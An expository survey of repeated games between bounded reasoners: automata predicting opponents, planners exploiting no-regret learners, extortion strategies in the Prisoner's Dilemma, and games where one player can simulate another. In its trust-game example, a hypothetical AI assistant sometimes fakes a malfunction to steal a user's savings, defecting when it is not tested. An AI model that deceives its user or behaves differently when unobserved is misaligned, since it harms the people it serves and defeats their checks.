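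Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that a player needs about min(|I|, |J|)^*k* states to predict an opponent with *k* states, where |I| and |J| are the numbers of actions available to the two players. For Matching Pennies this is 2^*k*, which is 1,024 for a 10-state opponent and about 10³⁰ for a 100-state one. Above this threshold, the stronger player does almost as well as if it knew each of the opponent's moves in advance.

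Far fewer states would not be enough, because the weaker reasoner can choose any of 2^*k* sequences and each plan can match only one of them without mistakes. A machine with a hundredth as many states as there are sequences therefore has a perfect plan for at most 1% of them.

An argument in Neyman's earlier chapter outlines why about 2^*k* states suffice. The stronger reasoner stores a long list of random guesses in its machine, each predicting the opponent's next *k* moves. The machine best-responds to the first guess until a move proves it wrong, then moves to the next. Each guess is right with probability 1/2^*k*, so a list several times longer than 2^*k* very probably contains a correct one.

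A correct guess can then keep winning forever. The opponent has only *k* states, so within *k* moves it must return to an earlier state. If the stronger reasoner's machine goes back to the matching point in its own sequence, both machines are where they were before, and the same winning rounds repeat. The machine can't observe the opponent's state, so each guess must also specify which stretch of the sequence to repeat. When *k* is large, there are fewer than *k*² stretches to choose from, so this lengthens the list by a factor that is small compared with 2^*k*.

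Neyman and Spencer improved on this argument by accepting guesses with a few mistakes. Many more guesses then qualify, and the machine loses only an occasional round. Performance therefore doesn't change abruptly at the threshold, and a machine with about 1.999^*k* states still wins nearly every round of Matching Pennies. Neyman and Spencer left open how well machines of smaller exponential size predict.

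In these proofs, the stronger reasoner also picks its machine at random. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) shows that one fixed machine is enough in Matching Pennies, which is also called odds and evens. With 2^*n* states times a polynomial factor, this machine beats every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. Any machine that can do this needs at least nearly 2^*n* states.

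### A predictor whose memory can grow

Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes an algorithm that eventually wins every round of Matching Pennies against any deterministic finite automaton, even though exponential size suggests that complete prediction is impractical. The algorithm's computing time per move and the number of rounds it needs to learn are both polynomial.

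The algorithm plays a test sequence and uses the opponent's replies as a label for the state the opponent has reached. For each label, it builds a list of moves that win from there. A lost round also reveals the winning move, because if heads lost, tails would have won. If a move on the list later loses, two different states must have shared a label, so the algorithm lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. A 10-state opponent has 45 pairs of states, so this happens at most 45 times. Once a list is long enough, the opponent must have gone round a cycle, and the algorithm repeats the winning moves for that cycle. If it doesn't know how many states the opponent has, it starts by assuming two and doubles the number whenever the assumption fails.

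This doesn't contradict Neyman and Spencer, because their stronger reasoner has a fixed memory, while Fortnow and Whang's can store the whole history of play. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2^*b* different states, so an algorithm with a few thousand bits of memory has far more than 2^*k* states when *k* is 1,000.

The models also differ in how much randomness helps the weaker reasoner. Choosing a machine at random before the game protects that player from an opponent with too few states to record the choice. It gives no lasting protection against Fortnow and Whang's algorithm, which beats every deterministic machine, however it was chosen.

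A player with unlimited computing power can learn faster still. It can list every *k*-state machine that fits the play so far and predict the move that most of them would make. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so the player makes at most *k* + 2*k* log₂ *k* mistakes. This is 76 against a 10-state machine and about 21,000 against a 1,000-state one. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) analyses play against such an unrestricted player. Neyman and Spencer report that the player's advantage is known to become complete if the number of rounds grows faster than *k* log *k*, and that it is conjectured to have no advantage if the number grows more slowly.

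| Stronger reasoner | What it uses to beat a *k*-state machine at Matching Pennies | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | About 2^*k* states | About 2^*k*, times a polynomial, with the guessing method |
| Polynomial-time algorithm | Memory that grows during the game | Polynomial in *k* |
| Unlimited player | Unlimited memory and computation | Somewhat more than *k* log *k* |

### Tossing coins during the game

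Tossing a fair coin in every round protects the weaker reasoner from all three, just as it does in a single round. A machine needs only one state to do this. Neyman calls the theory of zero-sum games trivial once machines can randomise their actions.

A program that lacks a fresh random bit for every round can generate a long sequence of moves from a few random bits. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) shows that when players are limited to polynomial-time computation, the number of random bits they need for near-equilibrium play can grow as slowly as, say, the square root of the number of rounds. This is possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on these functions. A player can use one to turn a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can distinguish from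 coin tosses.

If one-way functions did not exist, the player would need about as many random bits as there are rounds. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if the player had far fewer, an efficient opponent could predict some of its moves noticeably better than chance and profit from them.

A player with limited recall can still secure the equilibrium payoff against an opponent with perfect recall if the player's recall grows during the game. *Growth of Strategy Sets* shows that remembering the last *K* log *t* rounds at round *t* is enough, for some constant *K*. That number only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

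### When exploring is expensive

Whatever the opponent does in Matching Pennies, the predictor can win 1 by choosing correctly, so the opponent cannot reward or punish it for earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can get up to 5 against a cooperator but at most 1 against a defector, so the opponent can reward it by cooperating or punish it by defecting.

Fortnow and Whang use this to build a small machine that is very hard to exploit. It defects until the other player plays a secret sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. It then cooperates for as long as the other player defects, and starts again if the other player cooperates. The best strategy against it is to play the sequence and then defect forever, for a payoff of 5 per round. A machine with 31 states can store a sequence of 30 moves. However the other player searches, there is some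 sequence they won't have tried within the first 2³⁰ rounds, or about a billion.

Until the search succeeds, this machine behaves exactly like one that always defects, so the stronger reasoner can't know whether there is anything to find. Searching also lowers the reasoner's payoff, because a player who tries sequences with equal numbers of cooperations and defections averages 0.5 a round, when it could get 1 by always defecting. The machine's owner averages 3 during this time. The owner does badly only if the search succeeds, because it then gets 0 every round.

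The contrast becomes sharper if the opponent can be any polynomial-time program. In Matching Pennies, an algorithm can list all such programs, assume it faces the first, and move to the next whenever it loses. It will eventually reach the right one and win every round from then on. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with a highest payoff of 4, Fortnow and Whang construct an opponent against which a perfect strategy would average 4 but no computer program can average more than 2.5.

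### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), study a case where the stronger reasoner can always learn its opponent's strategy safely. The weaker reasoner must use a connected automaton, in which the other player's moves can lead from any state to any other. This gives the unrestricted stronger reasoner a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine the weaker reasoner might choose. It can experiment until it understands the machine and then play a best response forever. Experimenting doesn't lower its payoff, because only the long-run average counts and no mistake is permanent.

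This doesn't work without connectedness. Suppose one machine always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and another cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The stronger reasoner does best by defecting against the first, for a payoff of 5 a round, and cooperating with the second, for 3 a round. But the two machines behave identically until it defects, so no strategy is best against both. Fortnow and Whang handle such cases by judging the stronger reasoner only on how well it does after an initial learning period.

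The dominant strategy makes the stronger reasoner's behaviour predictable. A weaker reasoner who expects this strategy can choose the machine that gives the weaker side the highest payoff when the stronger reasoner best-responds to it. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. In repeated Chicken, a one-state machine that always dares is enough for this, because the stronger reasoner learns to swerve, as the predictor did in the one-shot game.

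Blackmail in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes a slightly larger machine. The following one has four states and is connected.

| State of the weaker reasoner's machine | Action | Next state if the stronger cooperates | Next state if the stronger defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (start) | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| **4** | Defect | 2 | 3 |

As long as the stronger reasoner cooperates, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. If the stronger reasoner defects, the machine defects until the stronger reasoner cooperates three times in a row.

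| Stronger reasoner's long-run behaviour | Stronger gets per round | Weaker gets per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| Defect whenever the machine cooperates, then cooperate three times | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The stronger reasoner can do no better than always cooperate, so it does, and it averages 1.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A larger machine could defect in just under two-thirds of rounds and punish resistance for longer, which would leave the stronger reasoner with barely more than 1 per round and give the machine's owner almost 4.33.

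Refusing to pay doesn't help the stronger reasoner once the game has begun, because the machine can't change. Refusal would help only if the weaker reasoner had expected it when choosing the machine, so the result depends on who can commit first. The weaker reasoner gains because its behaviour is fixed and its opponent can adapt. Having few states is no advantage in itself, since the stronger reasoner could run the same four-state machine against an opponent who adapted to it.

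Blackmail also requires some common interest. In a zero-sum game, whatever an automaton gains its opponent loses, so the opponent's best response is to minimize the automaton's payoff. Gilboa and Samet prove that in this case the stronger reasoner can push any finite automaton down to the payoff it could guarantee with a single fixed action, which is −1 in Matching Pennies.

### What a large gap changes in mixed-motive games

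The long-run equilibria of repeated games depend on how much each player can secure by itself. In Matching Pennies, an exponentially larger opponent lowers what the weaker reasoner can secure from 0 to −1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure 1 by always defecting, even if its opponent can predict it. Neyman and Spencer's theorem for games that are not zero-sum therefore allows the same range of outcomes as it would for equal players. Both players can get close to 3, or either one can get close to 4 while the other gets 1.5. The difference in size doesn't determine which of these equilibria they reach.

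A limit on the weaker reasoner can even benefit both players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players without such a limit defect throughout. They defect in the last round because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't protect any future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman shows that near-complete cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium if the smaller machine's size grows with the length of the game, but slower than exponentially, however large the other machine is.

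### From states to real agents

Counting states exaggerates how much more memory a predictor needs. A machine that repeats 1,000 random moves has 1,000 states, and predicting it perfectly takes a machine with about 2^1,000 states. But the list of moves takes up only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, and an opponent that knows its length can record it in the same amount of memory and predict every later move. A real agent in a zero-sum contest should therefore use fresh random numbers or a cryptographic generator with a secret seed instead of a hidden list. Both take little compute and work against a much more powerful opponent, unless that opponent can read the seed.

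The thresholds also assume that both sides choose their machines as well as possible. In the 11–20 game, the stronger reasoner repeated a cycle of five requests, which takes five states, while the weaker reasoner's rule of undercutting the last request needs at least nine. The smaller machine won because the stronger reasoner had found a weakness in its opponent's rule. The number of states doesn't measure how hard it is to find such a weakness.

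A predictor also needs enough rounds to learn its opponent's strategy. These payoffs are averages over an endless game, so losing a million rounds does not affect them. In a 50-round game, even an unlimited predictor may not have time to identify a 10-state opponent. In mixed-motive games, a short encounter also makes blackmail less reliable, since the game may end before the stronger reasoner learns which moves the machine's strategy requires of it.

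These bounds are not practical for agents that learn while they play. An agent with only 100 bits of working memory can be in about 10³⁰ states, and no predictor could have 2 to the power of 10³⁰ states. To exploit such an agent, an opponent has to know something about how it learns.

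## What can a planner extract from an opponent that only learns?

Many agents that learn while they play use one of a few standard algorithms, and an opponent that knows the algorithm can work out how the agent will respond to any sequence of moves. Researchers model this as a game repeated for *T* rounds between a learner and a planner, which most papers call the optimizer. The learner picks each move based on how well each of its actions would have done in earlier rounds. The planner knows the learner's algorithm and plans all its own moves in advance to maximise its total payoff.

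### Regret

A learner's external regret, or simply its regret, is what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent, minus what the learner earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T* whatever the opponent does, so that its average regret per round approaches 0.

One standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. For each action *i*, it keeps a running total *h*ᵢ of what that action would have earned if played in every round. It then plays action *i* with probability proportional to exp(*η* *h*ᵢ), where *η* (eta) is a small number that sets how quickly it reacts. If *η* is 0.01 and one of two actions leads by 100 points, the algorithm plays the leading action 73% of the time. A lead of 500 points raises this to 99.3%.

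Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm, so it rarely plays an action whose total payoff is clearly behind. Formally, if an action's total trails another's by more than *γT*, the algorithm plays it with probability at most *γ*, where *γ* shrinks towards 0 as the number of rounds *T* grows. A planner can exploit the fact that these totals give old rounds as much weight as recent ones.

### What a planner can always get

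*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a planner can earn nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The planner plays the leader's best strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Suppose any other reply gives the learner at least 0.01 less per round. If the learner's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it gave other replies in at most 100,000 of them, or 10%. This share approaches 0 as the game gets longer, because regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some alternative always equals or beats.

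In Chicken, the planner dares in every round. The learner's total for daring falls by 10 a round and its total for swerving by only 1, so it soon swerves almost every time, and the planner gets 1 a round. The planner becomes the leader without a commitment device, just by persisting, because the learner adapts to whatever it has seen.

In a zero-sum game, the planner can do only slightly better than the Stackelberg value. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) calculate how much better in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. In Matching Pennies, a planner who wants to match can alternate between heads and tails. After the planner shows heads, a learner using multiplicative weights leans slightly towards tails. The planner then shows tails, which wins slightly more than half the time and makes the learner's total payoffs for heads and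 tails equal again. With a learning rate of *η*, the planner gains about *η*/2 a round, or 50 points over 10,000 rounds if *η* is 0.01.

### A game in which the planner gets much more

When the learner has three or more actions and the game isn't zero-sum, the planner can sometimes earn far more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the planner picks the row and *ε* is a small positive number (they use the square root of *γ*).

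| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, *ε* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's only good outcome is Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the planner gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no reply by the learner gives the planner more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

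A planner can earn about *T* in total by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and the game lasts a million rounds. The learner's running totals then change as follows.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500,000 rounds of Top | 50,000 | −500,000 | 0 |
| After 50,000 further rounds of Bottom | 0 | −450,000 | 0 |
| After 500,000 rounds of Bottom | −450,000 | 0 | 0 |

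Left leads throughout the first phase, so the learner plays Left and the planner gets 0. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50,000 rounds and Right takes over. Mid is now the best response, but it starts half a million points behind and catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450,000 rounds, and the planner gets 2 in each. The total is 900,000, or about 880,000 against multiplicative weights with *η* = 0.001, which takes some time to settle on Left at the start.

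Even so, the learner's regret is close to 0, because it earned about 0 overall and no single action played throughout would have earned more. A learner can therefore have a no-regret guarantee and still be misled for almost half the game.

Auctioneers can exploit the same weakness in repeated auctions. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) cites an earlier result that if a bidder uses certain no-regret algorithms, the auctioneer can extract the full value the bidder places on the goods.

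### Learners that cannot be manipulated

Swap regret is a stricter measure that detects this kind of manipulation. For each action, it compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing some other action every time it played that one. In the game above, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner about 450,000 more. A no-swap-regret algorithm keeps its swap regret growing more slowly than *T*.

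Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can earn no more than about the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with low swap regret. Low swap regret means that, over the rounds in which the learner played Right, Right was close to a best response to the planner's average mix of moves. The planner therefore earned roughly what a leader would earn by committing to that mix and receiving Right in reply, which can't be more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds in which the learner played each other action.

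If the learner has only two actions, as in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies, ordinary no-regret is enough to keep a planner from beating the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. The learner could have swapped its actions in only three ways: replacing the first with the second, replacing the second with the first, or exchanging the two. No-regret ensures that neither replacement would have gained much. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, so it can't be large either.

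With more actions, weaker safeguards fail. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) describe an algorithm that has low regret over every stretch of the game, yet a planner earns 1/2 a round against it in a game whose Stackelberg value is 1/3. Mansour and colleagues prove that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold a planner to the Stackelberg value. If some sequence of payoffs gives an algorithm a swap regret of *R*, they can construct a game in which a planner earns *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows. Low swap regret is only moderately harder to guarantee than low ordinary regret. For a learner with *N* actions, the standard guarantees are larger by a factor of about √*N*, or roughly 3 for ten actions.

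This protection doesn't stop the planner from being the leader. In Chicken, a no-swap-regret learner still swerves and gets −1 a round. To do better, the learner's owner has to treat the choice of algorithm as a commitment too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study how to make that choice when the owner knows only how likely various planner payoffs are. Their best no-regret algorithm in effect offers each kind of planner a pattern of joint play, and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the planner deviates. They also report that in some games multiplicative weights is a poor choice whatever the owner believes about the planner, because another algorithm is never worse for the learner and sometimes better.

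### What the planner has to know and compute

So far the planner has known the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a planner without this knowledge can't reach the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. The proof uses two games that look identical to the planner because they differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the planner uses, some no-regret algorithm makes it fall short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A learner can make some bad moves and still be no-regret, and it can use those moves to keep the planner from finding out its payoffs.

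Knowing more about the learner's update rule can solve this problem. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that a planner can work out the payoffs of a two-action learner if every adjustment the learner makes raises its payoff. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a large set of games, an accurate simulator of the learner reduces the number of interactions needed to find a near-Stackelberg strategy from exponential in the number of actions to polynomial. Relying on predictions of the learner's payoffs is risky, though, because no method can guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when the predictions are good and low regret for the planner when they are bad.

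Even a fully informed planner may be unable to compute the best plan. Deng and colleagues picture the learner's running totals as a point in space. Each move by the planner pushes the point, and the point's position determines what the learner does next. The planner must find the most profitable route. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, show that a version of the travelling salesman problem can be encoded as this task. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every efficient method falls short of the best route by a fixed amount per round in some games against multiplicative weights.

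This gives the learner only limited protection. It applies to the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and efficient methods exist when each side has two actions. The planner can also compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently in any game whose payoffs it knows. Even a plan that isn't the best possible can be very profitable, like the two-phase plan above.

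### Several learners, and learners with budgets

An online marketplace may face many sellers whose algorithms all learn at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the marketplace's owner can still manipulate the sellers as a group, even if each uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. The sellers could protect themselves by sharing secret random numbers and acting as one learner, but competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

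Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, but in every round the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium of the game among themselves. No efficient method for this is known in general. Collina and colleagues prove that other algorithms can't avoid this difficulty, because any efficient way to protect the group while keeping each seller's regret low would also yield an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria.

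A learner with a budget can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. If an advertiser's bidding agent spends early, it may miss cheap opportunities later, but if it saves, the best ones may already have passed. A planner with its own budget can also gain by spending heavily in one phase and frugally in another. Fikioris and colleagues therefore measure the planner against the best it could do by committing to at most two phases, with the learner best-responding within its budget in each. Their efficient algorithm holds any planner to this value plus a total that grows only with the square root of *T*, and the learner can run it without knowing the planner's payoffs.

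### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it ignores how they might have changed if the learner had acted differently. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner therefore almost always defects. Whichever move the planner makes, defecting earns the learner at least 1 more than cooperating, so its regret grows by at least 1 each time it cooperates. The planner and the learner then each get about 1 a round. An opponent that sees how its behaviour affects the planner's later moves can do better, but the planner can also exploit it in a new way.

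In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a planner can fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores with a strategy that depends only on the last round. One such strategy gives the planner three times the opponent's surplus, where a player's surplus is its payoff above the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

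| Last round | Probability that the planner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Planner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the planner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Its average over a long game must be 0, because the planner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the matching entry in the third column, so the last column must also average 0. The planner's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

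| How often the opponent cooperates | Planner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the planner's three times as much. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more rounds doesn't help the opponent, because any strategy with a longer memory scores the same against the planner as some strategy that remembers a single round. They call the planner's strategy a zero-determinant strategy, after the determinant that they set to 0. With other zero-determinant strategies, the planner can hold the opponent's score at any value it chooses between 1 and 3.

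Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that adjusts its strategy in small steps to increase its own score. The planner used an extortion factor of 5, and in every run the opponent ended up at the highest score it could get, 1.59, which gave the planner 3.94. Press and Dyson haven't proved that this always happens. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) reports a similar result for a market in which firms choose how much to produce. An adapting firm gradually learned the cooperative output when it faced a fixed strategy of this kind.

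The planner gains less and less from raising the extortion factor. As the factor grows, the planner's best score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's score approaches 1, which leaves the opponent hardly any reason to cooperate.

### Refusing to pay

Press and Dyson write that, against an opponent who merely adapts, the planner can leave its strategy in place and doesn't have to think once the game has started.

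An opponent who understands the scheme can also defect, which hurts both sides, until the planner lowers its demand. Press and Dyson point out that this turns the game into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An opponent that refuses the factor-3 strategy gives up 0.91 a round, while the planner loses 2.73. But as with blackmail by a fixed machine, refusing is pointless if the planner has fixed its strategy and will not respond.

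Experiments with people fit this account. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortionate strategies outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous strategies, because people refused to cooperate fully. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played long games and knew their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity in these games, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People have less reason to punish a program that will not respond, although the longer games also gave them more time to learn which choices earned them more.

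The ability to replace an uncooperative partner makes extortion more profitable too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players with this power earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 cents if they weren't. Their partners earned 16.1 and 22.1 cents respectively.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Press and Dyson's title calls the adapting player an "evolutionary opponent". In a comment published in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak object that a single player adapts rather than evolves, because evolution happens to a population. A successful strategy spreads through a population and then has to play against copies of itself. If two extortioners each insist on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so they get 1 each.

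Suppose everyone uses the factor-3 strategy except one player who always cooperates. The cooperator earns 1.91 from every match. An extortioner earns 3.73 from its match with the cooperator but only 1 from each match with another extortioner. If everyone plays everyone else, each extortioner earns more than the cooperator in a group of three, the same in a group of four and less in any larger group.

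Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortioners persist only in very small populations. In larger ones, they can help cooperation get started, but they don't last. Adami and Hintze (2012) likewise found in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that these strategies evolve into less coercive ones. They can persist if they can recognise each other, since they can then exploit outsiders without exploiting one another.

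Generous strategies do much better. They reward cooperation, punish defection only mildly and never score more than their opponent. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations that could evolve any strategy with a one-round memory. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

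Extortion fares better when two separate populations evolve against each other, because extortioners then don't have to play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion benefits whichever population evolves more slowly. The faster one adapts to the slower one's demands, much as the learner in Chicken adapts to a planner who always dares.

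## What happens when only one player can simulate the other?

A player who can run a copy of its opponent can learn the opponent's move in advance, even if they play only once, whereas a planner needs many rounds to profit from what it knows about a learner. Running the copy takes money or computing time, so the player may not always want to do it. An opponent who knows this may take the chance that it won't be simulated.

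### The option to simulate

Kovařík and colleagues turn any two-player game into a simulation game by giving one player, the simulator, an extra action. This action reduces the simulator's payoff by *c* but lets it run the other player, learn exactly what that player will do (even if the player chooses at random), and best-respond. The simulated player chooses its action without knowing whether it has been simulated.

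The value of information is what this knowledge would be worth to the simulator if it were free:

Σ *p*(*b*) · max *u*(*a*, *b*) − max Σ *p*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*)

Here *p*(*b*) is the probability that the simulated player takes action *b*, *u*(*a*, *b*) is the simulator's payoff from answering with *a*, and each maximum is over the simulator's actions. The first term is the simulator's average payoff if it can choose the best answer to each action, and the second is its average payoff from the best single answer. In Matching Pennies, the value is 1 − 0 = 1 against a player who flips a fair coin, and 0 against a player who always shows heads, because simulating that player reveals nothing new.

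The simulator should always simulate if the value of information is above *c*, and never if it is below *c*. In an equilibrium where it simulates only some of the time, the two must therefore be equal. The simulated player makes them equal through its choice of probabilities, which determine how much there is to learn.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it fakes a malfunction and takes everything, so Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test environment before she decides. She then trusts the AI if it cooperates in the test and declines to use it if it doesn't. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

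| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, and both players get nothing. If the AI defects with probability *d*, trusting it earns Alice 25 − 125*d* on average, so she trusts it only if *d* is at most 20%. But the AI does better by defecting whenever there is any chance that she will trust it.

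With the last row, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes trusts the AI blindly and sometimes simulates it. Simulating saves her 100 whenever the AI would have defected, so its value is 100*d*. Setting this equal to the cost of 7 gives a defection rate of 7%. Alice's two options are then worth the same:

- Trusting blindly earns 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25.
- Simulating earns 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25.

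Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, or it would not mix them. Cooperating always earns it 25, while defecting earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. If she simulates with probability *s*, the expected payoffs are equal when 150 × (1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* is 5/6.

Alice therefore gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Only Alice can simulate, but Bobble benefits more because it had lacked a way to make itself trustworthy. Reliable cooperation would have given them 25 each, so Alice bears the whole shortfall of 8.75. She spends an average of 5.83 on simulation and loses the rest to thefts and missed profits when Bobble defects. Bobble succeeds in stealing only about 1.2% of the time, when it defects and Alice hasn't checked.

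The old outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation has at most a 28% chance of finding a deal worth 25, which doesn't justify paying 7. She walks out without simulating, and Bobble has no reason to change its strategy.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in games where a binding promise by the simulated player would leave both better off than any equilibrium does. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every original one.

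### Why cheaper simulation isn't used more

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls. In the trust equilibrium, she doesn't.

| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice gains | Bobble gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | No trust equilibrium | Never | 0 | 0 |

Alice's rate of simulation has to cancel Bobble's temptation to steal, and that temptation doesn't depend on what she pays the programmer. If a theft brought Bobble 50 instead of 150, she would simulate only half the time. The price instead affects how often Bobble steals. When simulation is cheap, even a small risk of theft makes it worthwhile, so Bobble can steal only rarely.

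Kovařík and colleagues show that every simulation game has only finitely many simulation costs at which the form of its equilibria changes. Between consecutive costs of this kind, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost.

The simulated player's payoff also stays the same between these costs. Bobble gains a lot from lowering the cost of inspecting its AI below 20, for example by sharing part of the source code. It gains nothing from lowering the cost further, although Alice would benefit.

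### When simulation does harm

In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the first wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. Guessing blindly, the first player averages −0.8. If simulating the second player reduces its payoff by *c*, it can guarantee a match and receive 1 − *c*, which is better than guessing when *c* is below 1.8. The second player loses 1 every time it is simulated, so it wants *c* to be as high as possible.

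Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose the first player proposes a joint business to the second. If the second accepts, each earns 100, and the second protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first can then try to steal the money by guessing the password. A correct guess raises the first player's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10, but a wrong guess sends the first player to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player wouldn't guess, and the business goes ahead.

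Simulation reveals the password, which lets the first player steal the money. If simulation is free, the second player therefore turns the proposal down and both get 0. If it costs 7, the second player can accept at most 7% of the time, because at any higher rate the first would always simulate and steal. The second player then expects 0, and the first expects about 7 instead of 100 because it cannot promise not to simulate. Both would be better off if simulation cost more than 100.

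A third example, the Commitment Game, hurts only the simulator, who picks the row.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the column player chooses L, the row player answers with D, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Now suppose the row player receives a small subsidy for simulating. Simulating then beats every other action, so the column player can expect to be simulated. The row player would answer L with D, giving the column player 1, and R with U, giving it 2. The column player therefore switches to R, and the payoffs become (1, 2), before counting the subsidy. The row player would gain overall only if the subsidy exceeded 1.

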